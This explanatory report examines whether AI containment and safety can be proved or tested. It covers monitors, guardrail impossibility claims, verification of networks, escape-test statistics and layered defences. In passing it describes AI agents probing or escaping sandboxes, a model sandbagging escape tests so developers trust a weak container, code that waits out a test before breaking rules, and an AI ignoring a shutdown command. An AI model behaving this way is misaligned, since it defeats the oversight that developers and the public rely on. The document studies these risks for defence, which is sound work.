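A time limit also makes the question decidable, but not easy. Pérez-Acle proved that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program for the full time allowed. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In an experiment with eight checkers, the one that ran each program for the full time was right about every contrary program. Each of the seven faster checkers was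 wrong about the program written to defeat it, at every time limit tested. A faster checker can avoid such errors only by sometimes giving no answer.

### Can a permission leak?

Computer security researchers knew about undecidability long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the user's or program's rights over the object, such as the right to read or write it. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

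Before granting a right, an owner would like to know whether it could later reach someone who should not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands and every starting table. They designed commands that make the table imitate any computer program, with the rights in the table's cells representing the program's data. A particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could predict every leak would solve a form of the halting problem.

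Harrison and colleagues also found restricted systems for which the question is decidable. One kind allows each command to make only one change to the table, but they admit that such systems are not very realistic. Creating a file and recording its owner, for example, takes two changes. The question is also decidable if no command can create new users or objects, but answering it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

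According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a textbook on computer security, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose security could be decided in time proportional to its size, a much better result obtained with a different restriction. A designer can therefore choose permission rules partly because they are easy to analyse.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". It meant only that those researchers had to consider restricted or individual cases. In 2009, 33 years later, the seL4 team completed its first proof about an individual kernel.

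### What a monitor can enforce

A container can also monitor a program as it runs and stop it before it breaks a rule. Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out the limits of this method in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper considers monitors that observe each step of a running program and can end the run, but have no information about what it will do later or what it might have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

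Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a specific step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor can enforce this rule without predicting whether the program will ever try to send a message. It only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, block any attempt to send.

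In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applied this theory to gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email or transferring money. The table lists examples from Schneider and Ray, along with the strict noninterference policy.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce exactly this rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No messages after reading a file | Yes | The forbidden message is a definite step |
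| No more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day | Yes | The monitor can keep a running total |
| Every payment eventually has a confirmation | No | The confirmation might always come later |
| No personal information to unapproved recipients | Only if it can recognise personal information reliably | Deciding what counts as personal requires judgement |
| Nothing the AI does changes what the world observes | No | The answer depends on other possible runs |

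Personal information is a problem because a gate would probably use another AI model to recognise it, and that model makes mistakes. Ray shows that, for a fixed set of cases and a fixed amount of information about each, the gate can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more harmless actions. Better information may extend that limit, but rearranging the same information cannot.

A monitor cannot enforce noninterference itself, for a different reason. Noninterference depends on how different possible runs compare, and a monitor observes only the run that happens. It can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, forbidding all messages after a program reads a secret file would prevent the program from leaking the file by message, but it would also block messages unrelated to the secret. A proof can sometimes establish noninterference without such a rule,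 because the prover can study the container's design and compare its possible runs.

A monitor also has to see every relevant action and be able to stop it. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and a rule restricting messages fails if the monitor misses one. Some events cannot be stopped. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a ten-second limit on waiting for a service, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) extended the theory to distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

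### A theorem about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a more recent impossibility proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to Vassilev, it shows that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here are mainly filters that determine which requests an AI model may answer, and adversarial prompts are requests written to get past them.

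Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

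A program could search through all prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of one of these statements, then output that statement's prompt. The only part of this program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million, that is about 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. A reliable checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although many of the statements are true.

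These unprovable truths are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from this argument. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, as is one that accepts only a dozen approved questions. To prove that no useful filter can stop every harmful prompt, one would need to specify which legitimate prompts a filter has to let through.

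The conclusion may still be right in practice, even without the proof, because there are countless ways to disguise a request in human language. NIST's advice, which also doesn't depend on the proof, is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the filters, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

The theorem applies to prompt filters, not to containers. A filter has to work out what a sentence means, while a network rule only has to check where a message is going. Designers of a container also assume that the AI might try anything, including whatever a malicious prompt tells it to do. If a prompt defeats every guardrail, the attacker controls the AI, but the AI still has to get past the container.

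### Does containment require complete control?

*The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) combines five arguments into a broader case that "complete control" of a superintelligent AI is impossible. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict all the AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation.

- Incompleteness: some orders contradict themselves. An AI cannot obey the command "Disobey this order" without disobeying it.
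- Indeterminacy: people disagree about morality, and nobody can write a complete set of moral rules for an AI to follow.
- Incorrigibility: an AI may resist correction. In one simulation, an AI ignored a command to shut down because its rewards gave it too little reason to comply.
- Unverifiability: by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. Haider infers that an AI could not prove that a more powerful successor would be safe.
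- Incomputability: this is the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues.

The first three arguments are about giving an AI orders or shaping what it wants, which are problems of alignment. They may be good reasons to doubt that anyone can fully control what a superintelligent AI tries to do, but that doubt is also a reason to have a container. A disconnected network cable carries no messages, regardless of what the AI values or which orders it ignores.

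Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself. People who verify a container use a proof checker to prove something about a different system. Like mathematicians, they assume that their rules of logic are sound, so they do not need the checker to prove its own soundness.

Complete control is therefore a much stronger requirement than containment. Haider is probably right that nobody can achieve complete control, but that does not mean nobody can prove a container secure. The paper's practical advice is also milder than its title. It recommends monitoring, human oversight and risk management, and treats formal verification as useful but imperfect.

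Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply to this kind of argument by proposing restrictions on the AI's design. They accept that no procedure can judge every possible AI, but point out that developers can build systems from parts whose properties they have already proved. They also suggest a filter for any model that is certain to halt. A judging program checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a standard answer already known to be acceptable, so the system releases only answers that satisfy the judge.

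This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. The filter also slows the system and may make its answers less accurate. A model that works in an open-ended loop, as an agent does, may never produce a final answer for the judge to examine. Developers can prevent that by limiting the number of steps, but this also limits the tasks the agent can finish.

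### The price of rejecting safe behaviour

The mathematics does rule out a general harm detector, a tool that could correctly determine for every program whether it will do harm. This matters to the company with the software-repairing agent because the agent's output is a program. A proof about the container can ensure that no repair leaves without approval, but the company still has to decide which repairs to approve.

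It does not need a correct verdict on every possible repair. Pérez-Acle writes the requirement as

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

where *P* is the set of all programs that obey the rules, *O* is the set that the company cannot do without, and *A* is the set it accepts. The company needs a checkable set *A* that includes everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. It can reject any other program, including many that would have been harmless.

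Linux already works this way for eBPF programs, which are small programs that extend the kernel. A verifier accepts only those it can prove safe, and programmers have to rewrite or abandon the rest. Another method is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a small program can check. The company could ask its agent to supply a proof with every repair, so that the agent does the hard work of writing the proof and the company does not have to trust the agent.

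A crude rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that accepts a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, using every possible example of some very simple model programs. The rule never accepted a program that broke the policy, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. For a policy of keeping a secret, a similar rule's acceptance rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact method exists for models this small, so these rejections come from the crudeness of the rules, not from undecidability.

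More careful checkers certify more of the harmless programs, but no reliable checker for programs in general can certify them all. For any such checker, someone can write a program that opens a safe if the checker certifies it and otherwise does nothing. Certifying this program would make the checker wrong, so a reliable checker never certifies it, even though the program is harmless as a result.

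Such programs rarely arise by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and tested each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and all of those broke the rule within 128 steps. A short test would work well on code that nobody had designed to evade it, but an agent that knew the test's length could write a program that waits until the test is over before breaking the rule. The company should therefore rely more on proofs than on tests, and accept that it will sometimes reject a good repair.

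## Could the AI itself be proved safe instead?

A company could prove its container secure and still install a harmful repair that its AI agent wrote. A proof about what the agent does would address that problem more directly. If the proof covered enough of the agent's behavior, the company would also depend less on the container.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general plan for such proofs. By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

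- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects people will accept
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can check.

The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate improves with more computation.

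The guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so developers do not have to examine the AI if another part of the system blocks every unsafe action. The undecidability results do not rule this out, because the verifier is allowed to reject safe actions that it cannot prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests only support conclusions about conditions like those tested. A self-driving car may do well for a million miles, then do worse once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

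### A robot in a warehouse

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that should never take an action likely to harm a person. They accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, but say that developers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. If an AI drives a robot around a warehouse, for instance, developers could define harm as the robot touching someone while it is moving.

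In the world model, the robot might have a top speed of 2 metres per second, start to brake within 0.1 seconds, and then slow by 4 metres per second every second. People walk at up to 2 metres per second, and the sensors detect anyone who comes within 2 metres. The specification is that the moving robot never touches a person. A small braking program, which the AI cannot override, stops the robot when the sensors detect someone and keeps it still until they have gone.

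The verifier has to show that the robot always stops in time. The robot travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and 2<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking. The two stages take 0.6 seconds in total, during which a person can come at most 1.2 metres closer. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 1.9 metres, which is less than 2 metres, so the robot stops before it touches anyone.

The argument holds for any AI, however capable, but only if the warehouse matches the model. If someone runs at 5 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 3.7 metres. Someone might also step out from behind a shelf only a metre away. And the robot could push a shelf onto a person, which this definition of harm leaves out because the robot doesn't touch them.

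Real sensors also fail sometimes, so the guarantee might have to be a probability. If each of two sensors misses a person one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If dust could block both sensors at once, they would both miss people far more often than that.

### Computers that run only proven code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a global industry standard that would build similar checks into computers. Hardware would have to provably meet its specification, and operating systems would run only proof-carrying code. Each program would have to come with a proof that it complies with a specification suited to the risk it poses.

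They would extend the same rule to actions through what they call provable contracts. Secure hardware in a drone, a robot, a graphics processor or a machine that makes chemicals would check each action against a formal specification before allowing it. Other contracts would control who may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

The programs that run under this scheme need not contain a neural network. A powerful AI could write ordinary code for a task, along with the proof. Or AI tools could work out what a trained network has learned and convert it into code. The first approach has become much more realistic now that AI agents write large proofs about software, but the second is much further off because researchers still understand only fragments of what large networks do.

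The scheme would also have to cover nearly all powerful hardware, because an AI running on an ordinary computer would not have to prove anything.

### Why a kernel is easier

People designed every function in the seL4 kernel for a purpose, so the verification team had something definite to prove about each one. No one decides what any particular parameter in a neural network is for. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs score well.

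Researchers can try to work this out afterwards, but their descriptions may be hard to turn into theorems. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Other researchers had identified two of its attention heads, components that determine which words the model draws on, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same word after very small changes to the numbers that represent the words. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. With changes four times as large, still far smaller than replacing a word, they could not prove it for either head on any sentence.

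A definition of harm is much harder to write than a rule about which program may use which part of a computer's memory. It has to account for a surgeon who injures a patient to prevent something worse, and for an accurate news report that ruins a business. If somebody acts on an AI's advice, the definition also has to specify whether the AI caused the result. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. Ideally, they say, society would decide collectively how much risk to accept.

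The world model is a further difficulty, because a proof about harm needs an accurate description of everything relevant that the AI might affect, while a kernel proof needs one of a processor. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making cautious assumptions where the facts are uncertain. In the warehouse, developers could assume that anyone might run at 5 metres per second, so they could make the robot stop when a person comes within 4 metres. The robot would be safer but get less done.

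Small errors in the model can matter a great deal if the AI searches through many plans for the one that scores best. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous plan is harmless, the plan passes the verifier. A capable AI may find such plans even without looking for errors, because breaking the real rules often makes a task easier.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

Researchers can already prove some properties of trained networks directly. If *f* is the function a network computes, the verifier has to show that

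*ψ*(*f*(*x*)) is true for every input *x* in a set *X*,

where *ψ* is the property the output should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write that the most widely studied property is local robustness. For an image classifier, this means that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than some small amount.

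Testing cannot cover all these variations, so verifiers calculate bounds on what each layer of the network can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how these bounds can be too wide, using two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these results, the simplest method gives a range of −4 to 4. But the answer is always 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, so the true range is −2 to 2. The method never misses a possible output, but it could not prove that the answer stays below 3.

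Better methods track how each result depends on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and calculate bounds for each. The number of cases may double with every unit in the network, so the running time can grow exponentially. Memory is another practical limit.

An annual competition gives a good idea of the network sizes involved. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives some of the networks listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

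| Network | Parameters | What a verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for messages to chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a message get the same label |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules for given ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in each colour value |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

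The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate does not generalize to all networks, because those who set the problems chose many of them to suit the tools. For example, they made the vision transformers unusually shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to verify them.

Even for image classifiers, the guarantees weaken quickly as the permitted changes grow. In one set of problems, a network trained to be robust labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66% would keep the correct label if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labelled about 57% correctly and was provably robust for 35%.

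Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which took two months to build. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but 94 from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, so users have to trust the whole verifier. Users of the seL4 proofs need to trust only a small checker.

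Language models are even harder to verify. They are transformers, which use attention to decide how much weight to give each word. These weights add up to one, so a change to one word can affect them all, and verifiers usually have to approximate the result. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. On a small transformer that tells handwritten zeros from ones, its method raised the share of images that could be certified from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 3% to 13%, even though the changes to the images were smaller.

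Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify that GPT-2 small as a whole would choose the same next word after very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they considered only the 20 most likely words, and for 20 of 50 when they considered the whole vocabulary. These certificates are not complete proofs, because they rest partly on an error margin that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled. A model with 405 billion parameters would be about 3,300 times as large as GPT-2 small.

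*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how variations in input affect language models, suggests that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. But the properties researchers prove about language models today have little to do with harm, since a model that gives the same dangerous instructions under every small change to its input is perfectly robust.

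### Dickson's objection and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the larger proposals require something engineers have long known to be impractical. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive strong guarantees. Even if they did, the verifier would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get.

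Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists do not know what about 40% of human RNA does, and a proof might require quantum chemistry calculations far beyond present methods. This problem would arise in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme if the specification for a machine that makes chemicals forbade any substance that could harm people. A list of banned substances would be much easier to check, but it would miss new harmful substances.

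In a reply to Dickson's post, a writer who is apparently Omohundro argued that people can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. The writer also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make many more applications possible. The forecast about theorem proving has held up well. Designing for verification is a good answer for software and hardware, but nobody can redesign the human body to make it easier to verify. Another participant, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, still called the proposals Dickson was criticising "wildly unrealistic".

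A more modest reply is that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. Chip designers prove small parts of a design correct and test the rest. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, cites a US military project that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that carried people. Expert attackers could not break the software. The proofs were about the software, so they did not require a complete theory of the outside world.

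The chatbot filter in the competition is a similar case. It is partly meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A proof can show that the filter gives the right label to every point in a region around the known rewordings of a question. The proof does not cover new rewordings that fall outside the region, or the larger language model that turns sentences into numbers for the filter.

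AI can also reduce the work. Ammann reports that in a 2025 test with over 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of them in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The models were given the specifications, and Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for a real system remains hard.

Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a general proof that an AI will never harm anyone, but weak against proofs about narrow systems with well-understood surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks it cannot replace other work on AI safety, partly because companies that gave up general-purpose AI for verified tools would fall behind their competitors.

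### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and originally directed. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its decisions.

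The programme has since changed direction. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said it had cancelled a competition to fund specialised machine-learning research because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

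Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping fleets of AI agents produce models, specifications and proofs. It is still meant to support systems like the warehouse robot, in which a monitor and a backup controller limit what the main controller can do.

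The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and the programme will end in late 2027.

A world model can take a lot of work to build. In an earlier project, researchers at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models before they could begin to offer guarantees about medicine supply chains.

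ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not to a failed attempt at a proof. Still, the programme, which set out to guarantee what AI does in the physical world, now puts much of its effort into proofs about software, including containment software. Ammann also says it is an open question how much AI agents can help the programme, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

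### Two proofs for one agent

The company with the software-repairing agent would find it easier to prove something about the container than about the agent. The kernel is small, and the policy can be stated in one sentence: only package requests, packages and approved repairs may cross the boundary. The proof also remains valid when the company replaces the model inside, whereas a proof about a network applies only to the exact parameters it covers, so further training would require a new one.

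But the container proof does not cover harm the agent causes through permitted actions. If the agent writes a fix that makes a hospital program calculate the wrong dose, and a reviewer approves it, the container has still enforced its policy correctly.

The company could reduce this risk by requiring a proof with each repair. Dalrymple's approach suits software because programming languages have exact rules, so much of the relevant world is already mathematical. The agent might prove that the repaired program never sends patient records to an unapproved address. Before it could prove that the program calculates doses correctly, somebody would have to specify the correct dose for every patient, which depends on medicine.

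Proofs about the agent's actions would still need a container, as the PocketFlow proof does. The warehouse brake protects people only if the AI cannot switch it off, and a check on repairs cannot stop an agent that can install its code by another route.

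## What could evidence short of proof establish?

Nobody has yet proved a complete container for a frontier model secure, and a developer who did would still have to check the proof's assumptions against real machines. Developers therefore also need evidence from escape tests, layers of defence and outside reviews. In security engineering, "assurance" means the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a security claim. How much assurance a developer can get without proof depends mainly on how rare an escape has to be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

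### What a failed attack shows

An escape shows that a container was insecure, but no number of failed attempts shows that it is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) traces this asymmetry to the fact that security concerns the future. An observer cannot tell whether a container that has held so far is secure or has a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Fuzzing automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Murray and van Oorschot point out that it gives assurance only if the software in use reaches only states that the fuzzer visited, which is extremely unlikely for any substantial program. A lack of published vulnerabilities can be even weaker evidence. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none for the isolation software behind one of the five products they studied, but they left it out of their ranking on that measure because hardly anyone had looked.

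Herley's argument also applies to the demand for proof. No observation could refute the claim that a container is insecure unless it comes with a proof. If a container without one held for ten years, someone defending the claim could reply that the right attack had not happened yet. The claim may still be true, but Herley warns that measures justified in this way accumulate, because new attacks can always justify adding a measure and no observation can justify dropping one. Herley thinks waste is less serious with formal verification than with measures such as password rules, because most of the cost of verification comes at the start. But a container that changes often needs new proofs, so less of its verification cost comes at the start.

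A claim that a container is good enough under stated conditions is more useful, because tests can refute it. For example, the company might claim that an agent using a particular model, with 12 hours and $10,000 of computation, will manage to read a file on the host in fewer than 1% of runs. Herley notes that a vaguer condition, such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", would let people dispute any result.

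### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the company runs *n* tests in which its agent tries to escape, and the agent never succeeds. With independent runs and a chance *p* of escape in each, the chance of *n* clean runs is again (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

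Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is accurate enough when *n* is more than 30.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
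| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true escape rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 1,000 runs without an escape cannot rule out a rate of 3,000 escapes per million runs.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 runs would keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 real runs, but to support that rate the company would first have to complete 300,000 tests without a failure. Many runs in SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar each, and a large company could afford 300,000 tests at that price. But Dinaburg's agent needed about 12 hours for its hardest escape, and 300,000 tests of that length would take 411 years of machine time.

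The bound also assumes that the testers notice every escape. If they would notice only half, 1,000 clean runs count as only 500, and the bound doubles to 0.6%. Testers can plant a secret file outside the container and count an escape whenever the agent reports its contents, but this fails if the agent escapes without revealing it.

### Failures too rare to measure

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. They may require that flight software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test such a claim. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average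 of 114 years for the first failure, and they would need more than one failure for a good estimate.

Developers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but each remaining bug tends to take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair but on only 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. An operator who patches a container after every escape can expect a similar slowdown, because the remaining flaws are the hardest to find.

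Statistical testing is still useful for more modest claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that guidance in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing for the most critical software, but also states that testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the aircraft requirement in 16 days. Testers cannot shorten the runs this way for an agent's container, because the agent's chance of escaping depends partly on how long it works. The agent may also search for an input that makes the container fail, unlike the sensors and pilots that supply inputs to flight software.

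### Why the next model may not get the same result

The 3/*n* rule applies to future runs only if they resemble the tests. Suppose a container has a flaw that today's model finds once in 100,000 runs and its successor finds once in 50. Today's model has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 tests without escaping. The successor would escape about 20 times in its first 1,000 runs.

The same model can also become more dangerous with a little extra training. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an experiment in which eight hours of training on a graphics processor, costing at most $36, improved an agent's results on hacking exercises by more than 40%.

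The results of a containment test also depend on its conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they were allowed to work, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model involved in its incident. The instructions OpenAI uses in its products make attacks on infrastructure much rarer, so a company that tested its container with those instructions would probably record far fewer escapes, even though the container was no stronger.

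The model also may not try its hardest during testing. If only 1% of the 1,000 test runs include a serious attempt to escape, the company has effectively tested the container only ten times. That is too few for the 3/*n* rule, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a serious attempt succeeds.

A model might hold back in an escape test because its training discourages hacking, because it gives up early, or because it wants its developers to trust a weak container. The developers can address the first two causes by telling the model to escape, rewarding it for success, and giving it more time than it would have in real use. They cannot rely on these methods if the model is deceiving them. Tests by human hackers and by other companies' models would then be better evidence, although both may be less skilled than the model being tested.

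### Three layers and the flaw they share

Layered defence seems to offer a way around these limits. Suppose a container has three layers, each of which fails in 1% of attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. The company could support the 1% figure with about 300 clean tests of each layer. To test the later layers, it would start the agent behind the earlier ones, as if it had already broken through them. It would need only 900 tests instead of the three million required to test the whole container directly.

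But suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three layers at once, such as an administrator's password that works on each of them. The total risk is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about once in 1,000. The shared weakness accounts for nearly all of it. Making each layer ten times stronger, or adding a fourth, would barely change the total.

Layers can fail together even if they have no component in common. Suppose a container has three layers, and 1% of attempts come from a highly skilled agent that has a 50% chance of beating each one. In the other 99%, the agent has a 0.5% chance. On average, each layer fails in about 1% of attempts. But the skilled agent beats all three layers in one of every eight of its attempts, so all three fail in about one attempt in 800 overall.

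The calculation also assumes that the agent must get through all three layers in a single attempt. An agent that can keep its position after beating a layer needs about 300 attempts, 100 for each layer, instead of a million. Babcock and colleagues wanted alarms between the layers because a reset after each detected intrusion forces the agent to start again.

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. But independence is hard to establish, because people who solve the same problem separately may still make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

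Testing whether program versions fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure.

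Layers are still worth having, but a developer should not simply multiply their failure rates to estimate the overall risk. It is safer to list everything the layers share, including kernels, passwords, suppliers and staff, and treat the chance that one of these fails as the minimum risk for the whole container.

### Standards written for other attackers

The Orange Book of 1985 graded computer systems that had to keep secrets from some of their own users. For a system to reach A1, the highest class, its developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and show that the design obeyed the policy. They also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels. But they needed only an informal argument that the code matched the design, so the seL4 proofs about source code go further than A1 required.

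The US later replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven evaluation assurance levels, all of which remain in the 2022 edition. At the lowest, EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether a product works as described. At EAL4 they also review its design and examine source code. EAL7 requires a formally verified design and independent testing of whether the product can resist highly capable attackers.

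A high level means there is strong evidence that the product does what its developer promised, but the promise may be narrow. A package server could reach a high level for protecting its users' passwords even if the evaluation did not cover what it forwards to the internet. Evaluators also rate attacks partly by the time, expertise and equipment they require. As AI makes expertise easier to obtain, an attack once rated difficult can become easy, so an old certificate may give too much confidence.

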